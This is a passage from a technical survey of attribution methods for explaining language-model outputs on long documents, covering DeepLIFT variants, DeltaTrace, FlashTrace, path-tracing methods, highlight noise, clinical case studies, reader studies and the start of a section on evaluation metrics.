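The Rescale rule also has trouble with evidence that works only in combination. If a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, 3 and 2, Rescale assigns a contribution of 0 to the first input and 2 to the second, although removing either one would reduce the output to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. It averages the effect of the positive contributions with and without the negative ones. In this example, RevealCancel assigns 1 to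 each input.

RevealCancel can amplify noise in a long text. Suppose a neuron switches on when its input exceeds 10, and half the words raise that input by 0.05 while the other half lower it by 0.05. In a 100-word text, the positive words add up to only 2.5, and Rescale and RevealCancel both give every word zero. In a 2,000-word text, they add up to 50. The neuron is still off because the negative words cancel them, but RevealCancel gives the positive words a total of 20 and the negative words −20. Shrikumar and colleagues noticed this kind of noise in their DNA experiments and reduced it by using RevealCancel in only one layer.

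### Choosing the reference

Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference critical and suggest asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they used a black image, the natural background. For DNA, they used the average frequency of each letter, or shuffled the sequence several times and averaged the results. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the explanation method SHAP, describes the reference as a "typical uninformative background value".

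Text has no obvious background to use as a reference, so users usually fill it with padding tokens or end-of-text tokens, or replace the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) with zeros. *DeepLift* in Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, uses zeros by default.

None of these references looks like a document. An all-zero embedding normally corresponds to no token in the vocabulary. Training software usually hides padding from the model, and an end-of-text token normally appears only once, at the end of a document. A few blanks in a short review are already unusual, but a model has almost certainly never learned to handle 20,000 in a row. These references also keep none of the document's words, whereas even LIME's altered copies keep about half.

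The model still produces a score for such an input, and DeepLIFT divides the difference between that score and the document's score among the tokens. If the contract scores 3 and the padding scores −2, the token contributions add up to 5, but if the reference is a row of end-of-text tokens that scores 2.5, they add up to only 0.5. The ranking of tokens can also change, because every multiplier depends on the activations in the reference run.

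Shuffling the contract to make a reference would keep its length and vocabulary, but shuffling works less well for text than for DNA. It breaks up a DNA motif but only moves a word like "Illinois". If the model pays little attention to word order, the shuffled contract gets almost the same score, which leaves almost no difference to explain. Averaging over ten references also takes about ten times as much computation as using one, because each requires its own comparison.

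### Attention changes two things at once

The Rescale rule applies to functions with one input. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both differ between the two runs.

In the LRP example, two tokens with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 5 and 10 give an output of 6. In the reference, both are the same padding token. If each has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, the output is 1, and DeepLIFT has to divide a difference of 5. The first token's weight is 0.3 higher than in the reference, and its value is 4 higher. The change in value accounts for 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the change in weight for 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Another 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 exists only because both changed, and the Rescale rule doesn't determine whether to assign it to the weight or the value.

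DeepLIFT software has often avoided the problem by using ordinary gradients for attention. PyHealth, a library for medical models, replaces gradients only for functions that act on one number at a time. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* explains that programs commonly keep a dictionary of the operations whose gradients they override, so the result depends on which operations it lists. With ordinary gradients, the scores in the example add up to 3.89 instead of 5.

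Captum's current source code also handles matrix products in which both factors change. It multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's two values, which splits the disputed 1.2 equally. It also breaks the softmax into simpler steps and applies a rule to each. However, it has no rules for fused attention kernels, layer normalization or SiLU (an activation function in many current language models), so these keep their ordinary gradients.

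With fused attention, DeepLIFT fits in memory on long documents, but its scores no longer add up to the true difference in output between the document and the reference. Without fused attention, the program has to keep the attention maps of both runs, which take more than 1,600 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model and 20,000 tokens. Captum can report the gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference, which it calls the convergence delta. A large gap is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't prove that each token's score is right, because errors can cancel.

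### DeltaTrace: the same idea for language models

DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, applies DeepLIFT's idea to every operation in a language model. It takes a prompt and a response that the model has already written, then runs the model twice. One run uses the original prompt. The other replaces the tokens to be explained with end-of-text tokens at the same positions and leaves everything else unchanged, so the user can mask a contract but keep the question. Both runs calculate the log-probability of the same response, and DeltaTrace divides the difference, ΔF, among the masked tokens.

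The backward pass uses secant slopes throughout. For products, it uses averages over the two runs, as Captum does. The first token's average weight is 0.65 and its average value is 3, so its change in value gets 0.65 × 4 = 2.6 and its change in weight gets 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The second token's changes in value and weight get 3.15 and −1.65. The four numbers add up to 5.

The credit for the weights then has to pass through the softmax to the matching scores. Because the weights always add up to 1, one can rise only if others fall. For each weight p, with subscript 0 for the reference run and 1 for the actual run, DeltaTrace calculates a logarithmic mean,

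ℓᵢ = (p₁ᵢ − p₀ᵢ) / (ln p₁ᵢ − ln p₀ᵢ).

If mᵢ is the slope that arrives at weight i and m̄ is the average of these slopes, weighted by ℓ, the slope for matching score i is

ℓᵢ · (mᵢ − m̄).

In the example, the logarithmic means are 0.64 and 0.33, the arriving slopes are 3 and 5.5, and their weighted average is 3.85. The first matching score gets a slope of −0.54 and rose from 0 to 1.39, so it contributes −0.75. The second score didn't change, so it contributes 0. The two values contribute 5.75, which brings the total to exactly 5. On the same two tokens, AttnLRP kept only 2.45 of 6.

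At the input, DeltaTrace multiplies each token's slopes by the change in its embedding and adds the results to get the token's score. The token scores sum to ΔF, and a user can add them up for a sentence or passage without changing their meaning. Since the target is one number for the whole response, a single backward pass covers all the response's tokens.

Like FlashAttention, DeltaTrace also avoids storing the attention maps by rebuilding them in small blocks, here for both runs. One sweep collects the averages that the softmax rule needs, and further sweeps calculate the slopes. It recomputes the other activations one layer at a time. Memory use therefore grows linearly with the text's length. For 20,000 tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model, the stored layer outputs of both runs would take about 10 GB. The computation is equivalent to roughly six forward runs, or 13 seconds.

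The same approach works for Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that updates a memory token by token, much as Mamba does. Each update multiplies several quantities that differ between the runs, and how credit is divided among them depends on the order in which the calculation changes them. DeltaTrace calculates the credit in two opposite orders and averages the results.

### How much evidence it finds

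Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released with their method, FlashTrace. Of the seven methods compared, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks and the best MAS score on 11.

In variable tracking, the model has to follow a chain of assignments such as X2 = X1 through irrelevant text. DeltaTrace recovered 87.75% of the evidence, about 8 points more than the best older method, Information Flow Routes (79.41%), a 2024 method that traces contributions through the model's internal representations. AttnLRP recovered 78.95% and FlashTrace 76.57%. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several passages, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 42 of 48 examples and DeltaTrace in 41.

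The retrieval tasks produced much lower figures. They hide sentences in a collection of essays, and each sentence assigns a "magic number" to a key. The model has to find the numbers for several keys, or several numbers for one key. The known evidence is the text of the hidden sentences. The inputs have 1,024 tokens, so selecting the top 10% yields about 102 tokens. The second column of the table shows the highest possible recovery if each hidden sentence has 20 tokens.

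| facts to find | most the budget allows | DeltaTrace, several keys | FlashTrace, several keys | DeltaTrace, one key | FlashTrace, one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 46% | 78% | 53% |
| 4 | 100% | 47% | 40% | 57% | 49% |
| 8 | 64% | 14% | 8% | 25% | 20% |

With eight keys, DeltaTrace recovered only 13.59%. The budget lowers the maximum possible recovery to about 64%, but it can't explain a figure that low. The maximum would be 13.59% only if each hidden sentence were about 94 tokens long. Selecting tokens at random would recover 10% on average, so DeltaTrace did only slightly better than chance.

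The question itself may have taken up many of the 102 places, since it lists all eight keys and the model needs those words. Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens from the passage in variable tracking, but they used a different selection for retrieval, which may include the question. This would also explain why masking one sentence at a time recovered just 1%, far below chance. That test gives every token in a sentence the same score, so one long question could fill all 102 places.

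However, the budget is only part of the explanation. The deletion tests have no such limit, and with eight keys DeltaTrace still did worse than FlashTrace on RISE (0.43 against 0.35) and MAS (0.60 against 0.43), where lower is better.

On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, DeltaTrace recovered more evidence than FlashTrace on all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. These tests used 1,024 tokens, which is only about two and a half pages. DeltaTrace needs little enough memory to run on much longer documents, but these results don't show how accurate it would be on them.

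### The reference still decides what the scores mean

DeltaTrace handles attention, saturation and memory far better than the original DeepLIFT rules, but it needs a reference just as much. Liang and colleagues tried only end-of-text tokens as the reference. Their deletion tests use the same tokens as masks, so the input at the last step of each test, when every eligible token is masked, is DeltaTrace's reference. The tests therefore measure the same kind of change that DeltaTrace was built to explain, which gives it an advantage over methods such as AttnLRP. Replacing the deleted words with ordinary text might change how the methods rank.

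The total also depends on what the model can answer without the document. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 with a passage about Mount Everest and 0.85 with the passage masked, because the model learned the fact in training. ΔF is then only 0.06, which correctly indicates that the passage as a whole made little difference. But individual tokens can still have large positive and negative scores that cancel out, and a reader who sees only the highlighted words would think the passage made a large difference.

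A more natural reference for the contract would be the same contract with "New York" in place of "Illinois". Both texts would be ordinary contracts, and the difference between their scores would have a clear meaning. But DeepLIFT always gives a score of zero to a token that is the same in both runs, so it can give credit to every token only if the reference changes all of them. With this reference, all the credit would go to the replaced words, and the user would have to know in advance which words to replace.

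If the reference were another contract of the same length, it would resemble a real document but differ from the input in nearly every word. Each word's score would then depend partly on the word at the same position in the reference, and averaging out this effect would require many references. At 13 seconds each, 50 references would take about 11 minutes for a 20,000-token document, still much less than the 78 minutes LIME needs.

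## When the answer is long too: reasoning tokens absorb the credit

So far, the output to explain has been a single number, such as the probability that Illinois law governs a contract. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, quoting and comparing clauses and checking its conclusions, there are thousands more tokens to explain. The explanations also become less informative, because much of the credit goes to the model's own writing rather than to the document.

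### Thousands of targets

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes the usual way to explain a long answer with a method built for single tokens. This approach applies the method to each answer token, discards the scores for tokens the model wrote itself, and adds up the rest. At 8.5 seconds per LRP explanation for a 20,000-token contract, explaining 5,000 output tokens would take almost 12 hours.

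Like DeltaTrace, some older methods can avoid most of this work. LRP's backward pass is linear, so starting it from all 5,000 tokens at once gives the sum of their separate explanations. LIME needs no extra runs either, because one run of an altered copy gives the probability of every token in a fixed response. Information Flow Routes can't take this shortcut because it measures contributions with absolute values, which don't simply add up.

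A plain total counts every token equally, so an idea that the model generates and then drops has as much weight as the step that settled the answer. Explaining only the last token doesn't solve this. When Pan and colleagues tried it on HotpotQA, they recovered 16% of the known evidence, compared with 38% when they explained the whole answer.

### Where the credit stops

Suppose the model writes "Section 14 names Illinois law" and then answers "yes". Each word it writes becomes an input for the steps that follow. LRP's backward pass ends at the inputs, so relevance that reaches the written word "Illinois" stays there, even though the model wrote it only because of the contract. Some relevance still reaches the contract, because the model's internal state at each written word also carries information from it.

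Perturbation has a similar problem. If a program deletes Section 14 but leaves the model's reasoning in place, the model can still base its answer on the sentence written in that reasoning, so the answer's probability hardly changes.

Pan and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen3-8B with a variable-tracking puzzle that the model solved both with and without writing out its reasoning first. They used AttnLRP to explain the final answer. With written reasoning, the share of attribution on the model's own tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the input's share fell from 19% to 7%. The top 10% of input tokens by attribution contained 26% of the evidence when the model answered immediately and 9% when it reasoned first, about what a random selection would contain.

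Since recovery fell, the order of the input tokens must have become worse, in addition to their share of the credit shrinking. The ranking leaves out the model's own tokens, so shrinking all the input scores equally wouldn't change it. The order probably became worse because the answer takes the decisive fact from the reasoning, so its remaining direct links to the input have more to do with wording or format.

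However, the pilot used a single example. The paper is also inconsistent about the method. The main text names AttnLRP, but an appendix describes the baseline for the recovery figures as perturbation. Results from larger tests are mixed. Liang and colleagues tested AttnLRP and FlashTrace again when they evaluated DeltaTrace. The table compares the two teams' recovery figures on the variable-tracking tasks where both selected 10% of the tokens.

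| | AttnLRP, Pan | AttnLRP, Liang | FlashTrace, Pan | FlashTrace, Liang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, 3 parallel chains | 21% | 83% | 70% | 72% |
| 4 steps, 1 chain | 23% | 71% | 76% | 68% |

Liang and colleagues left the question and instructions out of the ranking. In the original test, that text may have filled much of AttnLRP's budget. If so, AttnLRP was already finding most of the evidence, despite the reasoning in between. On the tasks with sentences hidden in essays, FlashTrace stayed ahead in both tests, for example by 46% to 21% with two keys in the rerun. Reasoning can clearly absorb credit, but it is uncertain how much this harms the ranking of the input.

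### How FlashTrace works

FlashTrace addresses both the computing time and the absorbed credit. It builds on Information Flow Routes, which scores what each source token *j* passes to a later token *i* through attention: a vector vⱼ multiplied by the attention weight αᵢⱼ. The score of a contribution z to a target vector y is

proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute values. This measures how much smaller the target would be without the contribution.

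Instead of scoring each answer token separately, FlashTrace adds their vectors into one target. It also adds up what each source token contributes to them. Since vⱼ is the same for every answer token, the program can take it out of the sum:

Σᵢ αᵢⱼvⱼ = vⱼ · Σᵢ αᵢⱼ.

It therefore sums the attention weights, which are single numbers, and handles each long vector only once. With 5,000 answer tokens and 4,096 numbers per vector, the work per source token falls from about 20 million operations to about 9,000.

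For example, suppose the vectors of two answer tokens add up to (3, 1). A source token has the vector (2, −1) and attention weights of 0.6 and 0.1, so it contributes 0.7 × (2, −1) = (1.4, −0.7). Without it, the total would be (1.6, 1.7) and the sum of absolute values would fall from 4 to 3.3, so the token scores 0.7. Another token contributes (−0.7, 1.4). Removing it would raise the sum of absolute values to 4.1, so it scores 0. FlashTrace scales the scores within each layer and adds them over all heads and layers.

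The next stage traces the credit that the reasoning received. Suppose the first pass gives 90% of the credit to the reasoning and 10% to the contract. FlashTrace then makes the reasoning the new target and weights each reasoning token by the credit that token received. If the second pass assigns 40% to the contract and 60% to the reasoning, the contract's total becomes 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%. A third pass with the same split would add 0.9 × 0.6 × 40%, or about 22 percentage points. Pan and colleagues use one tracing step in their main tests.

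### Speed and accuracy

FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds to explain a 5,000-token answer, while Information Flow Routes, the next fastest method in that comparison, took more than 38 minutes. But the input had only 100 tokens, so the test measured speed on a long answer, not a long document. On HotpotQA inputs of 4,096 tokens, AttnLRP was the fastest of the three at 2.6 seconds, followed by FlashTrace at 9.1 and Information Flow Routes at 12.7.

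Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive version that traces every reasoning token separately. They used MoreHopQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The table includes FlashTrace with different numbers of tracing steps. Lower RISE and MAS scores are better.

| method on MoreHopQA | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace, no tracing | 0.127 | 0.209 |
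| FlashTrace, one step | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| FlashTrace, three steps | 0.133 | 0.209 |
| exhaustive tracing | 0.116 | 0.193 |

The exhaustive version took 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace took 0.72. Pan and colleagues describe the two methods' accuracy as matching, but FlashTrace's scores are 10% and 6% worse. For a short response, 11 seconds may be a reasonable wait for the better result. Tracing through the reasoning made almost no difference here. Most of FlashTrace's lead over Information Flow Routes came from treating the answer as one target.

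In another test with longer HotpotQA inputs, FlashTrace's RISE score improved from 0.036 at 2,048 tokens to 0.025 at 4,096, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign that the method stays reliable on longer texts. But Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP improved as well. The deletion test masks 5% of the input at a time, which is about 102 tokens in the shorter texts and 205 in the longer ones, so the same amount of evidence fits more easily into the first masking step of a longer text.

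FlashTrace also needs the attention weights, which fused kernels discard. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, storing the attention weights of all layers brought peak memory to 35.4 GiB. Recomputing them one layer at a time reduced the peak to 13.4 GiB but took 42% longer.

The formula replaces negative results with zero, so the scores can't show that a clause counted against the answer. Contributions to different answer tokens can also cancel out when FlashTrace adds the vectors, although Pan and colleagues didn't see this harm their results. They found that the method struggles when many tokens each supply a little evidence, and that formatting and connecting words sometimes get too much credit. Long documents often have both problems. When these problems occur, Pan and colleagues advise users to treat the scores as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

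### Following every path

Walker and Ewetz had already proposed CAGE, which traces reasoning sentence by sentence. For each sentence the model writes, an attribution method of the user's choice scores all earlier sentences, including those in the reasoning. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1.

In the contract example, suppose 80% of the credit for the sentence "Section 14 names Illinois law" goes to the clause and 20% to the user's question. Of the credit for the answer, 90% goes to that sentence and 10% directly to the question. A method that counts only direct links to the prompt gives the question all the credit. CAGE multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths, so the clause gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and the question gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%.

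Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. They measured the percentage of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE raised this from 19% to 44% for Qwen3-4B when the scores came from masking sentences. Some of the gain may arise because the measure rewards an even spread of credit, and adding up many paths tends to produce one. But CAGE also improved results on every deletion test, by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets.

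CAGE's scores have no sign either. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative values and left out the scaling, signs flipped along the paths and some scores became enormous.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, apply a similar idea to individual tokens in models that answer questions about images. They criticize FlashTrace for following only a few steps, because evidence can reach the answer through many weak paths. In one of their examples, the answer depends on an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

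Their method, VTRACE, builds a table W with the direct contribution of every token to every later one. Multiplying the table by itself gives the paths with two steps, multiplying again gives those with three, and so on. Tokens influence only later tokens, so the series ends, and a program can calculate the sum directly:

W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Direct links gave the image 0.7% of the answer's credit. Paths of up to two steps raised this to 1.6%, paths of up to eight steps to 6.2%, and all paths together to 8.5%. Without the sum over paths, VTRACE's deletion score for images and text worsened from 0.187 to 0.273.

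This conflicts with the MoreHopQA results, where extra tracing steps didn't help. One possible reason is that FlashTrace merges all the reasoning tokens into one target at each step, which mixes up separate paths. The exhaustive version, which keeps them apart, did better. The right depth may also depend on the underlying scores. When Yuan and colleagues added their path sum to Information Flow Routes, it worked best when each additional step halved a path's weight.

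Neither CAGE nor VTRACE has been shown to work on long documents. Yuan and colleagues list long contexts among the settings they have yet to test. They also found that VTRACE can miss parts of an image that the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect. A contract clause that influences the answer without appearing in the reasoning might be missed in the same way.

Computing time is manageable if the units are sentences. Running the model once with a sentence masked shows that sentence's effect on everything the model wrote afterward, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of sentences. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method with the same linear growth for tracing links within the reasoning. A 20,000-token contract with 5,000 tokens of reasoning has about 1,250 sentences, and masking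 each in turn would take about an hour of GPU time by the earlier formula. Masking one sentence at a time still underrates repeated facts, and reasoning that restates the contract adds more repetition.

Memory becomes the limit for methods that link individual tokens. At 4 bytes per entry, VTRACE's table would take 2.5 GB for the contract and its reasoning, but 4,000 GB for a million tokens. Linking 20-token sentences instead would shrink the larger table to 10 GB.

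## What a reader can do with a few highlighted words in a long document

Even if every attribution score were correct, a reader would still have to interpret them. LIME selects ten words by default, which is one for every five pages of a 50-page contract. A reader who finds "Illinois" highlighted on page 12, "notwithstanding" on page 31 and "days" on page 44 can't tell whether the three belong together. If one of the ten words is "shall", LIME's display marks every occurrence, which could add hundreds of highlights.

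Many evidence-recovery tests select the top 10% of tokens. For a 20,000-token contract, that gives 2,000 highlights, or 40 per page. Together they would fill five pages, but without the sentences that give them meaning. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) tests only the highest-ranked highlights, because people tend to focus on a few causes of an event.

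A good display can restore some of the context. The 2018 hospital study *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* shows the highlights from one patient's 175,639-token record on a timeline, with a close-up of the first 24 hours of the latest stay. The highlights include antibiotics, signs of cancer-related fluid around the lungs and "pleurx", the trade name of a chest tube. A doctor can follow them because the timeline shows when staff recorded each one. But this is one example, and its highlights came from models trained on separate parts of the record for the demonstration.

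### Why false highlights multiply

Suppose the scores of irrelevant tokens vary at random and follow a bell curve, and a method highlights any token that scores more than three standard deviations above the average. Each irrelevant token then has a 0.00135 probability of being highlighted. A 200-token review would have 0.27 false highlights on average, and about three quarters of such reviews would have none. A 20,000-token document would have 27 on average.

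Each text in the table has 20 evidence tokens added to it. Their scores average three standard deviations above the background and vary as much as those of the other tokens.

| background tokens | false highlights above three standard deviations | evidence tokens above three standard deviations | evidence among the ten highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.27 | 10 | about 10 |
| 20,000 | 27 | 10 | about 6 |
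| 1,000,000 | 1,350 | 10 | about 2 |

A stricter threshold removes evidence along with false highlights. At 3.9 standard deviations, the contract has about one false highlight, but only about four of the 20 evidence tokens are still highlighted. Real scores may also have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, 144 of the 20,000 background tokens would exceed three standard deviations.

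Running LIME again exposes some of its false highlights, because each run draws new altered copies of the document and random highlights change from run to run. LRP gives practically the same scores every time, so rerunning it does not help a reader tell false highlights from true ones.

### Adding up the scores of a passage

Software can reduce the noise by adding up the scores of neighbouring tokens and highlighting whole passages. If each of n tokens has an average signal m and independent noise with a standard deviation s, the signals add up to nm but the noise grows only to s√n, so

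signal-to-noise ratio of the sum = √n · m / s.

If the 50 tokens of a clause each score one standard deviation above the background on average, only about one of them exceeds three standard deviations, and a reader can't distinguish it from the 27 false highlights. But the clause's scores add up to 50, and the standard deviation of a 50-token total is about 7.1, so the clause is about seven standard deviations above a typical passage. Among the contract's 400 passages of this length, the highest background total would be only about three standard deviations above average.

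This works because the evidence is consistent. If a clause contains one decisive word that scores 5 and 49 irrelevant ones, the word raises the total by only 0.7 of a standard deviation, too little for the clause to stand out. A display that shows passage totals should therefore also mark the strongest individual words. Totals are also less reliable when neighbouring tokens share errors. With a correlation of 0.1 between the errors in a passage, the first clause falls from seven standard deviations above average to 2.9, about as high as the highest-scoring background passage.

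Adding up token scores within each passage suits LRP and DeepLIFT, because their scores are shares of a total. LIME's default coefficients are less suitable because each one covers every occurrence of a word, so the sums would count the same effect again in every passage that contains the word. Grouping the tokens is easy. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), which traces clinical summaries back to their sources, splits the source into sentences and assigns each token to the sentence that contains it. Methods that score passages directly don't need this step.

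Adding up signed scores can hide an important passage. Suppose a clause reads "Illinois law governs this agreement, but New York law governs Section 9", and five of its tokens score +6 while another five score −6. The total is zero, the same as for a passage with no influence. Adding up positive and negative scores separately reveals the conflict, but it also stops random scores from cancelling out. A 50-token passage with only random scores has totals of about +20 and −20. If the clause has 40 other tokens with random scores, its totals are about +46 and −46, so it still stands out if the reader can compare it with other passages of the same length.

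### Technical standards and hospital notes

The clearest example of explanation methods failing on long documents is in *Limitations of Feature Attribution in Long Text Classification of Standards* (Beckh, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), which analysed about 1,000 technical standards in which people had marked the evidence for each label. It tested two methods on a classifier that assessed the standards' technological suitability. Generating an explanation took at least five minutes on average, and the explanations didn't overlap with the marked evidence.

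The time alone would be a problem. Seeliger's *AI Readiness of Standards* describes the wider project to find out which of about 30,000 standards in Germany's national collection were ready for the use of AI. At five minutes each, explaining one prediction per standard would take one machine more than 100 days.

The lack of overlap is surprising because chance alone should produce some matches in a large sample. If experts marked 1% of a document, ten words chosen at random would hit marked text in about one document in ten. The lack of matches suggests a systematic cause, and Beckh and colleagues discuss possible ones in the task, the model and the explanation methods.

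The human marks had problems too. According to Seeliger, experts' judgments depended heavily on their backgrounds and on what they took AI to mean, and some disagreement remained after review. The labelling tool couldn't mark tables or graphs and handled passages that crossed a page break badly. Watermarks sometimes made it mark an entire page by accident, and delays led experts to attach the wrong label. The experts also used knowledge that wasn't in the document, such as the content of other standards it referred to, and no highlight could match that evidence.

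Results on long documents aren't always this poor. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) examined models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, which average about 6,000 tokens. Their explanation method multiplies attention weights by gradient-based scores. For the best model, the highlights included at least one token marked as correct in about 80% of 586 cases. In about half of the remaining cases, the highlighted words had the same meaning as the marked ones, for example because the diagnosis also appeared elsewhere.

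Diagnosis codes are a much easier target than readiness for AI because the marked evidence averages about two words and often names the condition, as "hypertension" does. The researchers had also picked the models with the best explanation scores and used human marks to set the threshold for highlighting. One correct token may not help much. "Pirin", a fragment of "aspirin", means little by itself, so Beckh and colleagues recommend highlighting whole words. They think directing a medical coder to the right part of the text is often enough, so they count a near match when the highlights include at least one token from every marked passage and any other highlighted tokens lie within ten tokens of the evidence.

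Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, had less success with LIME. They trained ModernBERT, a newer BERT-style model, to predict whether a kidney stone patient's stay was longer than the median, using 467 discharge summaries cut off at 1,024 tokens. Across 20 summaries, the words that most often appeared in LIME's top ten included "no", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores. Medical terms such as "ureteral" and "cystoscopy" became prominent only after the researchers filtered out the other words.

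In another test, Miok and colleagues made 500 altered copies of an invented note about a patient with chest pain. The model gave a long stay a probability above 75% for 86 of them, although some copies were barely readable. The copies look unlike real notes, but even the intact note was unusual for a model trained only on kidney-stone patients. Miok and colleagues also criticize SHAP and describe LIME's results as unstable, but they tested only LIME and didn't compare repeated runs. The repeated sampling by Zhou and colleagues is still stronger evidence of instability.

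### A wrong explanation or an unexpected clue?

When a method highlights "and" or an underscore, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may be using something that no doctor would mark. The underscores could be a real clue, because the hospital database uses them to replace names and dates, and a longer stay may produce a note with more of both. "No" can also be important in a medical note, since it separates "fever" from "no fever". Filtering out such words makes an explanation more plausible, but it may also remove evidence of a flaw in the model.

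A deletion test can help separate the two possibilities. When Miok and colleagues removed LIME's top ten words one at a time, the first one or two usually caused a sharp drop in the model's confidence, while random words had a weaker effect. Deletions after the third or fourth changed little, so LIME had found some words that mattered, but the rest of its list was mostly unimportant. However, the researchers didn't report whether the trivial words were among the first few. Deleting only the trivial words and comparing the result with deleting equally common words would have been more informative.

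Some highlights may reflect the explanation method itself, since Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) found in *Explanation Bias is a Product* that attribution methods favour particular words and positions. LIME is also not the only method that highlights trivial words. *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure* used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference input and the real one, and had to set aside words such as "in", "to" and "with".

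Researchers can test an explanation more definitively with a planted clue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, describes inserting a word into the training data as a shortcut to the label, confirming that the trained model uses it, and checking whether the explanation ranks it near the top. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong. Comparing the explanation with words that people marked can't show this, because it measures only whether the explanation seems plausible to people.

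A prediction task may not have one correct set of words to highlight. Beckh, Heuser and Rüping (2025), in *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles*, applied the same explanation method to ten diagnosis-coding models that differed only in their random starting points. The average Jaccard index between two models' highlights was 0.52 to 0.57, roughly the overlap between two lists of ten tokens that share seven.

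In 17 cases, coders had marked all the relevant text. A single model's highlights covered 60% to 63% of that text on average, and the combined highlights of all ten models covered 86% or 87%. Combining them also lowered the share of highlighted tokens that coders had marked, from 70% to 49% with one training method and from 74% to 57% with another, although some of the extra highlights were valid evidence that the coders had missed. The combined list is still short, at 10 or 11 tokens per document, and is useful to a coder who needs every mention of a disease, but it no longer explains any one model's prediction.

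### Tests with readers

Recent user studies have tested related forms of evidence, such as retrieved passages and highlighted reasoning, but attribution highlights in a 50-page document remain largely untested. In the most informative study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked AI-generated answers about three popular science articles, with 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another saw three paragraphs that a search program had matched to the answer, and the last saw only an AI-written explanation.

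| | full article | three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| correct judgments | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| wrong answers accepted, calculated from the rows above | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Overall accuracy differed only slightly, and not statistically significantly, but there was a large difference in how people handled errors. With an AI explanation, they accepted about 60% of the wrong answers. With the paragraphs, they saved over a quarter of the time and didn't accept wrong answers so often, but they rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for the full article. For answers that were lists or summaries, people did best with the full article, and significantly better than with the explanation. Many contract questions are of this kind because the answer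 depends on several clauses.

Highlights can also make people too trusting. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts it used in a question and in its own reasoning. With the highlights, people checked answers about 15 seconds faster but were also more inclined to believe the answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more often when individual tokens were marked as uncertain, but they didn't get better at detecting its errors.

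The number of highlights may matter less than their purpose. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) added 116 highlighted phrases to a scientific paper, linked them to points in the paper's figures, and found no significant increase in readers' workload. But the study was small, and its statistical tests couldn't establish that the workload was the same. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), where an AI identified fake reviews, participants wanted fewer and more selective highlights. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

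Such a note could be as persuasive as the explanations that led people to accept wrong answers, unless readers can easily check it. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants had easy access to the source documents, and explanations didn't increase over-reliance. Participants often used the documents to spot convincing but misleading explanations.

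The source text also has to include enough context. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people tested a system that returns the text behind an answer. One result named a police officer as "involved", but the excerpt didn't make clear whether the officer had used force. For longer excerpts, one participant found it very helpful to have the relevant sentences highlighted and linked to the parts of the answer they supported.

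## How explanations of long texts are tested, and why the tests disagree

Studies with readers are slow, so researchers mostly use automatic scores to compare attribution methods. These scores come from work on images and short texts, and the same value can mean something different on a long document. A method's score also depends heavily on the details of the test, as AttnLRP's conflicting results on variable tracking show.

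### The four scores

Let f(x) be the target for the full text and f(x₋ₖ) the target after the tester removes the k highest-scored pieces. AOPC is the average fall over K removals:

AOPC = (1/K) · Σ [f(x) − f(x₋ₖ)], for k = 1 to K.

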